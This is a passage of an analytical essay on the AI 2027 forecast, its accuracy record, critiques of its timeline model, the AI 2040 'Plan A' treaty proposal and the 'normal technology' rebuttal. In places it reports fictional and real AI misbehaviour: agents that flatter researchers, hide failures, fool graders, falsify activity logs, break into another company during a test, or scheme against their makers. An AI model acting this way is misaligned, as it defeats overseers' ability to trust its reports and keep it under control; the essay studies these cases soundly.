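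An adviser could use the same method on AI 2027. She would start with 100 possible futures and estimate in how many a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. She would then estimate in how many of those China has stolen an American model, and in how many of those a committee then votes to keep using a system it has reason to distrust. Each number can be no larger than the one before it. She would then go back to the full 100 and count the futures that end in the same disaster by a route the story leaves out.

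The method may work better on some parts of a scenario than on others. Tversky and Kahneman found the error in the Linda problem much harder to correct, even when they argued the point with people or asked them to bet. People made that error because Linda fitted a type, and so does Agent-4 in AI 2027, a brilliant schemer that deceives its makers. Readers who have learned to discount the plot may still find Agent-4 more believable than an AI that fails in a dull way no story has described.

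## How accurate has AI 2027 been?

By late 2026, readers could compare about a year and a half of AI 2027's storyline with actual events. They could do the same with the story Kokotajlo published in August 2021, which had earned him his reputation as a forecaster.

### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* forecast 2022 to 2026 one year at a time, much as his group later did in AI 2027. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the predictions with him and called them "frighteningly accurate".

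In 2021, when language models did little more than continue a text, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that call on each other and check each other's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He expected the AI assistant to arrive in 2026. He expected companies to earn enough in 2023 to recoup training runs of more than $100 million. He also expected America to clash with China over chips, though he dated the restrictions to 2024 and they came in 2022. He wrote that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue over the confusing results. The blackmail test that troubled the House committee in 2025 fits that description well.

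His largest error concerned propaganda. He expected partisan AI to push Americans into separate online worlds by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using different technology, and he now thinks he was "probably just wrong about this overall". He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He says the number is already in the billions.

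Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that "he got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo says he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years. A fair test of his method would also include the forgotten stories that other people wrote in 2021.

When Collier asked how much this record should make her trust AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 forecasts fewer years ahead, which makes it easier to get right. But it has to predict more changes in the technology, including models that learn continuously, entirely new designs, and automated AI research.

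### How the group graded itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first comparison of AI 2027 with real events, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. It converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario was published and took about six months to reach $500 billion, in October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

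The overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category of prediction gives 58–66%. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they already expected computing power to grow and were less sure what effects that would have.

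They then recalculated the scenario's dates at the slower pace. In AI 2027, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted dates are mid-2028 to mid-2030.

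In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the rise came from a change in which predictions the group counted. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of the worst misses, but also the late-2025 computing predictions, which had gone better. The following table gives some of the predictions from both gradings.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What the group found |
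|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months on one index, probably an underestimate |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |
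| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders, mid-2026 | yes | not yet |

The top score on the benchmark had started at 72%, so the models gained 2.5 points, while AI 2027 had predicted a gain of 13. Other forecasters surveyed in 2025 also overestimated progress on the benchmark. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

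The group calls its forecast of public attention to AI its "biggest predictive error", because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no progress. It suspects the survey is a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and that most of the public had ignored the attack on Hugging Face or dismissed it as hype. The group conceded that strangers should trust the survey over the group's own impressions.

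### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI 2027 described some kinds of misbehaviour well. In its late-2025 section, Agent-1 tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed a task. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate that real systems had tried to fool graders and falsify records of their own activity.

AI 2027 also predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

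The attack on Hugging Face came earlier than anything comparable in AI 2027. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team worries that Agent-2 could break out and survive on outside servers if it tried. In July 2026, real agents broke into another company during a test. They were far less careful than Agent-4, which hides its disloyalty for as long as it can. Saying that events are moving at 70% or 90% of the scenario's pace does not capture that this problem arrived earlier and in a cruder form.

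### A curve that ignores its starting point

The most detailed technical criticism came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that name. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* examines the code that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive.

The main target was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With AI 2027's starting values, this gives a horizon after *t* months of

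H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, after which the formula breaks down. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The starting horizon does not appear inside the bracket, so it has almost no effect on when the curve shoots upwards. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, about 60 billion times shorter than the model's starting horizon, Lifland's central date on this curve would be only eight months later, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. If doublings took a constant 4.5 months, it would be more than 13 years later. A Reddit user who put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation found that the median moved to 2035 but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The starting horizon therefore had a large effect on the median but little effect on the most likely year,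 which gave AI 2027 its title.

The data also did not determine the shape of the curve. METR had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them about equally well. For 2030, one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In a broader comparison, titotal drew six curves, each with an argument for it, and found when each would reach the horizon that Jurkovic (a month and a half) or Lifland (ten years) thought a superhuman coder needed.

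| Assumption about the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with Jurkovic's central estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
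| Growth levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of them. The mid-2026 dates have since failed, because in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed full automation of coding in the future.

Titotal also found that, when run backwards, the formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%. The group's preferred method began by fitting a curve to scores on the RE-Bench research tasks, but titotal found that the code never used that curve. It used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master the benchmark instead.

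### What the group conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors. They apologised for a graph they had shared widely, which did not represent the model's usual output. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training them, because titotal had shown that, if anything, it implied the opposite. They also agreed that they should have explained that the RE-Bench dates were adjusted by judgement.

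Lifland and his colleagues did not give up the forecast. They argued that a model limited to what has been measured would leave out factors that matter, and that theirs was still the "least bad" available. They said it gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without assuming that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes less time than the last. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs to suit what he already believed, but probably had to some extent. He also hesitated to add a warning about how much the model relied on intuition because he feared readers would then dismiss it, but he added one in December.

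*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but argues that in places it demands too close a match with past data. That is a fair reply, since the forecast's point is that the future will differ from the past. It does less to answer the nanosecond test, which showed that almost any data would have produced much the same forecast.

The faulty graph later affected the grading of AI 2027's accuracy. METR's time horizon measurements are running at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. Progress therefore looks on pace or about a third too slow, depending on whether the simulation or the published curve counts as AI 2027's prediction.

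By August 2026 the group itself was making some of titotal's points. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding and that disagreement about acceleration leads to vastly different dates. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes this difference doubles at a steady rate.

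Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If today's uplift were 1.2, the same calculation would give spring 2029. This method's growth curve doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, so a lower starting point does produce a later date. But the inputs are uncertain. They come partly from a survey in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate it.

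### The forecast dates in order

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been moving their AGI forecasts earlier for years before AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when AI 2027 was published. The table shows their medians since then. The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full automation of coding, which should come first, is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI.

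| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Lifland attributes his July 2025 change to corrections to the model and to a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the return in April 2026. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude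 Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI and for coding each moved about a year and a half. The gap between "December 2030" and "mid-2028" is two and a half years because the first date is for AGI and the second is for coding. The "about 50% chance by end of 2028" he gave the Senate in September 2026 was for AI research and development as a whole, a harder task than coding alone. In November the AI Futures Project titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

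The group has also changed what its dates mean. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but in August the group admitted that it "hadn't thought much about this" and that some members had assumed the opposite. The dates now assume that no one deliberately slows development. This is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to check, since a deliberate slowdown would excuse a missed date.

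### How the delay became news

The press reported the later dates in January 2026, after the group released its new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the business magazine Inc. wrote that Kokotajlo had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In AI 2027's race ending, AI ends humanity in 2030, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when he published the scenario.

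Several publications compared the old most likely year with a new median. They also presented the default dates on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, though those dates came from Lifland's estimates, which were later than Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication. In a reply to a reader below the project's correction, Lifland said that only one had responded, and that it denied anything was wrong.

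Some articles were more careful than their headlines. Antena 3, a Romanian news channel that summarised the Guardian's report, mentioned that 2027 had been a most likely date and that others in the group expected a later one. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that his group's estimates had been longer than 2027 at publication. But it presented the revision alongside comments from sceptics. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, said that many people had pushed their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, said that even a superintelligent computer would not automatically fit into strategy documents that governments had spent 20 years writing.

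Marcus said the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed", and Krishnan's anger in the White House followed the same news. Both had a point, because the group's median forecasts had moved years later and it had done little to publicise the old ones. But the delay was weak evidence against the rest of the scenario, and the forecasts did not keep moving later. An official who dropped the subject in January would have relied on figures that the group replaced in April.

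### What the record says about the rest of the story

Most of AI 2027's predictions that can be checked so far concern trends already under way in April 2025, so someone who expected AI to level off in 2027 could have made nearly the same forecast for 2025 and 2026. Suppose a reader gave a takeoff like AI 2027's a 20% chance, and suppose growth like that of the past 18 months was 1.5 times as likely if such a takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. Her estimate should then rise to about 27%. The record is a small reason to take the scenario more seriously.

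Benchmark scores are weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than they seem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, yet it advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much after predicting scores that were too high. Someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late either because she thinks scores will rise slowly or because she thinks high scores will mean little.

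AI 2027's record is worst on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that would distinguish a takeoff from ordinary growth. In the scenario, AI software research runs at 1.9 times its normal pace by the end of 2026. The group graded this measure as far behind schedule, but one of the graders said in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because of a lower estimate of the starting point, not slower growth since. Estimates of the uplift for coding alone range from 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, a result METR thinks is too low, to an average of 4 in the Anthropic survey. The range is so wide that neither the group nor its critics can show whether the feedback loop at the centre of the scenario has started.

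The political predictions have also done worse than the commercial ones, as in *What 2026 looks like* and Aschenbrenner's essay. China has not rallied its industry around one company, and American companies have stayed much closer together than AI 2027 predicted. This matters more for the later part of the scenario than for the part already graded, because the 2027 events depend on what Beijing steals, how far OpenBrain leads and how a committee votes.

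The next results may not show whether AI 2027 is on schedule. In a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the story's dates, AI can complete tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. In a run of the newer model that matches the same dates, the task length is about a year. A result between those lengths would be ahead of AI 2027 according to the April 2025 model but behind it according to the newer one. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

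## Are scenario authors exploring the future or campaigning?

Grading *AI 2027* against events makes sense only if its authors meant it as a forecast. They say they did, but in July 2026 the group published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which they called Plan A and introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

Lifland and Dean also worked on both scenarios. Scott Alexander wrote some of the new text but stayed off the author list. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he explains that he had written less this time and wanted to discuss the plan as he liked "with less PR blowback". When a team publishes a forecast of disaster and then a plan for avoiding it, readers may suspect that the forecast was part of a campaign from the start.

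### What Plan A proposes

In the new story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the winner makes a deal with China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres open to inspectors from both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes China hides the rest, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

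The deal depends on open research. Some data centres would be used only to answer customers' queries, which would stay private. Limits on the connections between their chips would make it very inefficient to train new models there. Companies would train models elsewhere and publish all of that work. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that this would let each country check that the other was keeping to the deal. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government could monopolise the technology.

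Both governments would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Those AIs would spend several years working out how to make more powerful systems trustworthy. Around 2040, people would give the AIs final control over things such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow. This is a slowdown only by the group's standards, since Kokotajlo expects that governments in the 2030s would want to limit economic growth to something like one doubling a year.

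The plan has a dangerous side effect. If the deal collapsed, the world would have far more computing power than when the deal began. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. If going from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year, it would then take about five weeks. The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which builders would fit the new data centres with switches that let either government destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

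The scenario sets this plan beside four others, here in order of speed.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | races to superintelligence |
| C | slows down by a few months, using up part of its lead over China |
| B | slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | makes a verified deal with China, and both scale up slowly |
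| S | makes a deal to shut development down |

The group does not recommend Plan S because it doubts that a complete halt would last. Alexander points to arms control, where the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026 and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

The *AI 2040* team does not expect governments to follow its advice. TIMEWELL's company blog post *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gives the team's estimates as 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D. The Lawfare host, Kevin Frazier, said that after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. If both accounts are right, Kokotajlo began as the most hopeful member of the team.

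### Where the advice stops and the prediction starts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends adopting Plan A and predicts the events that would follow. According to Alexander, the writers had the American government make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that would benefit them. The scenario is therefore a forecast conditional on Washington following the writers' advice.

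Readers have struggled to find this division in the story itself. Richard Ngo, a researcher who criticised drafts for the group, calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo complains that a reader cannot tell which parts to aim for and which the authors included for realism. For example, the handover of power in 2040 gives the scenario its title, so it looks like a central recommendation. Yet Mowshowitz says the authors would prefer a slower handover, and Alexander says that superintelligence follows so quickly only for "narrative flow". Alexander would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

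Larsen has pointed critics to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, but a busy official is unlikely to look for it. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), avoids the problem by assuming no UK policy intervention, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes.

### Scenario scrutiny

The group wrote its recommendation as a story because it believes that stories expose bad plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) describes the method, which tests a policy by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it works. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is failing to act in their own interest for no good reason. If the writer cannot make the policy succeed without such lapses, the policy has a problem.

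One of their examples is legal liability, which Senator Hawley wanted for AI companies. Suppose AI 2027 included a law, passed by Congress in 2026, making developers pay for any harm their AI causes, even if they had been careful. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company and does not know whether it can trust it. Agent-4 has not harmed anyone outside the company, so nobody can sue. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain would lose its lead immediately if it shut Agent-4 down, whereas a lawsuit is only a remote possibility. If the worst happens, no court will be left to award damages. The law might have discouraged some reckless product launches earlier in the year, but it has little bearing on whether OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, which is the most important decision in the story.

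Liability works in a different scenario, where a criminal uses a publicly available model to empty thousands of bank accounts. The banks sue, the developer pays, its insurer insists on better safeguards, and other developers adopt them to avoid similar losses. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that someone mainly worried about criminals could reasonably favour liability. Scrutinising scenarios therefore shows which dangers a policy could address. Whether to adopt the policy also depends on how likely those dangers are, which a scenario doesn't establish.

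The method also exposed a fault in the group's own plan. While drafting, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could verify the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and made the technology a higher priority in their own policy work. A list of recommendations could have hidden this gap by including both "agree on a pause" and "verify compliance" without showing which has to come first.

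The author of a story controls all the characters. One reader of the post objected that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would like policymakers to go further and hold war games, in which an opponent tries to break the plan. His example was the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a Japanese rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had ships waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they thought the Americans did not know the fleet was coming, but the Americans did know and were waiting.

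Outside readers noticed, as the authors had not, that almost nothing important happens in Plan A until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks that domestic regulation should probably come first, because it is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

### How neutral is the team?

Turner and Kokotajlo tested liability against AI 2027, so the performance of a rival policy depended on the group's own forecast. This is a legitimate use of a forecast, but it gives the group an interest in people accepting the forecast.

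The endings of *AI 2027* raise the same concern. Everyone dies in one, and a small group controls superintelligence in the other. In 2025 the authors presented the scenario as one of many possible futures, but the introduction to *AI 2040* says the group had predicted that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Kokotajlo used *AI 2027* in a similar way on the podcast, when he suggested to people who think the world will muddle through that the scenario might be what muddling through looks like. The scenario was first a best guess and is now a premise in an argument for a treaty.

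Plan A's six authors start from the same premises. Greenblatt, who joined for Plan A, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. That is a good reason to listen to him, but he and his five co-authors all signed an introduction stating that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years and have no remotely adequate plan for controlling it. Alexander, who agrees, has also recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology Plan A needs. Outside critics such as Ngo can improve a draft but do not choose its premises.

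The group also adapted its work to its audience. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group moved its ideas about governing outer space out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them too weird. Someone also warned Alexander not to call the plan's payments to citizens a universal basic income. These are ordinary editorial choices, but Kokotajlo's explanation for the emphasis on China is more serious. He told Lawfare that the group writes so much about the race with China because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms and the group wants to start from their existing views. Ngo had complained that this emphasis strengthens a harmful narrative, and Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right.

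Kokotajlo was talking about the group's work in general, which includes AI 2027. He may well have predicted a race regardless of what Washington thought. But a forecaster who gives China a leading role partly because his readers already worry about China has let the audience influence the forecast. This remark by the scenario's lead author is the strongest evidence against its neutrality.

Going by its stated priorities, however, the AI Futures Project is not mainly campaigning. In the comments on its blog's scenario scrutiny post, a reader asked whom the group was trying to reach. Kokotajlo answered that its top priority was being correct, and its second was explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Reaching powerful groups was "maybe third". He said he talks to people in government, but that this is not his main concern. When the news site Semafor asked whether a more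 optimistic message might sell better, he replied, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy many people with "clumsy framing" and hoped that savvier people would turn the work into something compelling.

The same Semafor article describes the group as advocating a pause, and the introduction to *AI 2040* says its authors "wish to advocate for something that is actually good". Plan A is therefore advocacy, and Kokotajlo's answer makes more sense as a claim that the group chose its recommendation on merit rather than on what Congress might pass. He told Axios, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good even if your audience will probably not listen.

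AI 2027 is also poor campaigning in some respects. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, repeats the criticism that it offered no practical way forward. Its happier ending concentrates computing power in one company, which is nearly the opposite of what the group now wants. Its authors also moved their forecast dates later, though this brought them ridicule. The evidence suggests that they wrote AI 2027 as an honest forecast, with some concessions to its audience, and have since used it in a campaign.

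### The critics of fiction and the critics of restraint

Some critics think a story is the wrong form for a policy proposal. Charlie Bullock, who likes the piece, calls it "a work of fiction" and jokes that he would like to start his next draft bill with a 25,000-word novella set in Victorian London. *Plan A by AI 2040* places the piece halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, though the review largely endorses its advice. Semafor's reporter compares the piece to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

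A story can also hide a disputed assumption among its details. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the scenario's economics weak even for someone who accepts its technology, so he doubts the rest of the imagined world and the recommendations that depend on it. A treaty proposal without a story would not need to describe the economy of 2035. Because the scenario does describe it, Pethokoukis can criticize it, and an official could find an error before acting on the plan.

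Other people think the group should campaign more openly. In a comment on the scenario scrutiny post, a reader who does not believe in an AI takeover by 2027 told Kokotajlo that his behaviour did not match his message. The reader argued that people who expected disaster within a year or two would form a political action committee, tell their followers to call Congress and try to go viral. Kokotajlo replied that he had never been that confident about the date. He said that his skill was thinking about the future and that other people would do the advocacy better. He also felt caught between critics who accused him of panicking and others who accused him of not panicking enough.

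The reader's charge of inconsistency is weak, because people who believe in a danger can reasonably divide the work between them. He had a better point when he argued that the group should say plainly whether it thinks the matter is urgent. Otherwise its allies think it is moving too slowly and its opponents think it is writing silly science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by openly calling for a worldwide halt. Their story about Sable illustrates that request, and readers don't mistake it for a neutral forecast. But they have not achieved a halt, and there is no fair comparison of how much each approach has influenced officials.

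Restraint may even be the better way to gain influence. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader could not see who such scenarios were for, since few politicians would read them to the end. Another guessed that politicians' staff read them, and that writing scenarios raises a person's standing as an adviser. He doubted that Senator Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo without AI 2027. If the second reader is right, a reputation for forecasting gives a campaigner access that open campaigning might not, so readers have good reason to ask how well the campaigner forecasts.

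### Asking for calibration, and asking for feasibility

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A single scenario cannot show this, because it either comes true or does not. Judging calibration requires many predictions with probabilities, made in advance and scored whether or not the results help the author's cause. The AI Futures Project has published its dates and graded its own predictions, including the ones it got wrong. Its motives matter less where such a record exists, because forecasters can be well calibrated or badly wrong whether or not they are campaigning.

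The predictions in Plan A will probably never be tested this way, because they apply only if governments adopt the plan. Readers have to judge its feasibility instead, by asking who would have to act and why they would. Alexander says that China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and a tie would suit it. Some commentators Mowshowitz discusses reply that China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that kept America ahead, and that America would insist on staying ahead. The two views are compatible only if Washington is prepared to give up its lead. Another reader thought that Canadian voters would reject thousands of Chinese data centres no matter how good the economics were. A commenter under Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement asked why an American president facing such an unpopular industry would not simply take over the companies.

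A feasible plan also has to last. Under Mowshowitz's review, someone writing for the group put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50%. Multiplying Kokotajlo's 18% by one half gives about a 9% chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it in working order until 2040. The plan could still be worth recommending if partial success helps. Greenblatt thinks it would, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. But if the deal failed after a few years of building data centres, and nobody used the destruction switches, the race would restart at a much higher speed. Officials therefore need to know what situation they would face if the plan were left unfinished at each stage.

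She also needs to estimate the probability that the plan's premise is right. Mowshowitz, who takes the premise seriously, says adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving in time for the plan to matter. The plan is then worth adopting only if its benefit in that case is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times the loss if superintelligence doesn't arrive in time. At 10%, the benefit would have to be more than nine times the loss. Timothy B. Lee, a writer who found the whole scenario implausible, would put the chance lower still, so he and the authors could agree on every detail of the verification scheme and still disagree about whether to build it.

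## How does the "normal technology" account compete for officials' attention?

Officials who doubt that superintelligence will arrive in time for Plan A to matter can draw on a well-developed argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread and change society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They call AI "normal" but expect its effects to be profound. Their view is a description of today's AI, a forecast, and advice on how to treat the technology, so it competes with AI 2027 over policy as well as dates.

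### Why they expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, such as the large language model, and building useful products with it. Diffusion, the spread of those products through society, takes longer still because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work. Faster invention does not remove these later delays.

The "normal technology" account's main example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from simply electrifying their plants. The gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

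Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness.

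Even popular AI products can take up little of people's time. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. These figures are more than two years old, so they don't show how people use AI today.

The "normal technology" argument is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves, where most of AI 2027 takes place. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of research inside a laboratory matters less than it seems. They also argue that AI cannot learn to drive safely, test a drug or run an economy without slow contact with the real world, however good its technical design.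 The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group, led by Kokotajlo, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant.

In a footnote to a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

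### Capability and power

They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, because they do not think people, animals and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to consider a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Human bodies have hardly changed since prehistory, but people with modern tools can alter the climate. They therefore argue that the fair comparison is between an AI and people who are using AI, and they expect the AI to have little or no advantage in most work.

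"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but disputes that a more capable system must also become more powerful. An agent that is brilliant at accounting cannot empty a company's bank account if nobody has given it access. The paper therefore proposes relying on limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs, many of which engineers already use. "AI 2027" expects such controls to fail against a sufficiently capable system, so it puts much more weight on whether the system's goals match ours.

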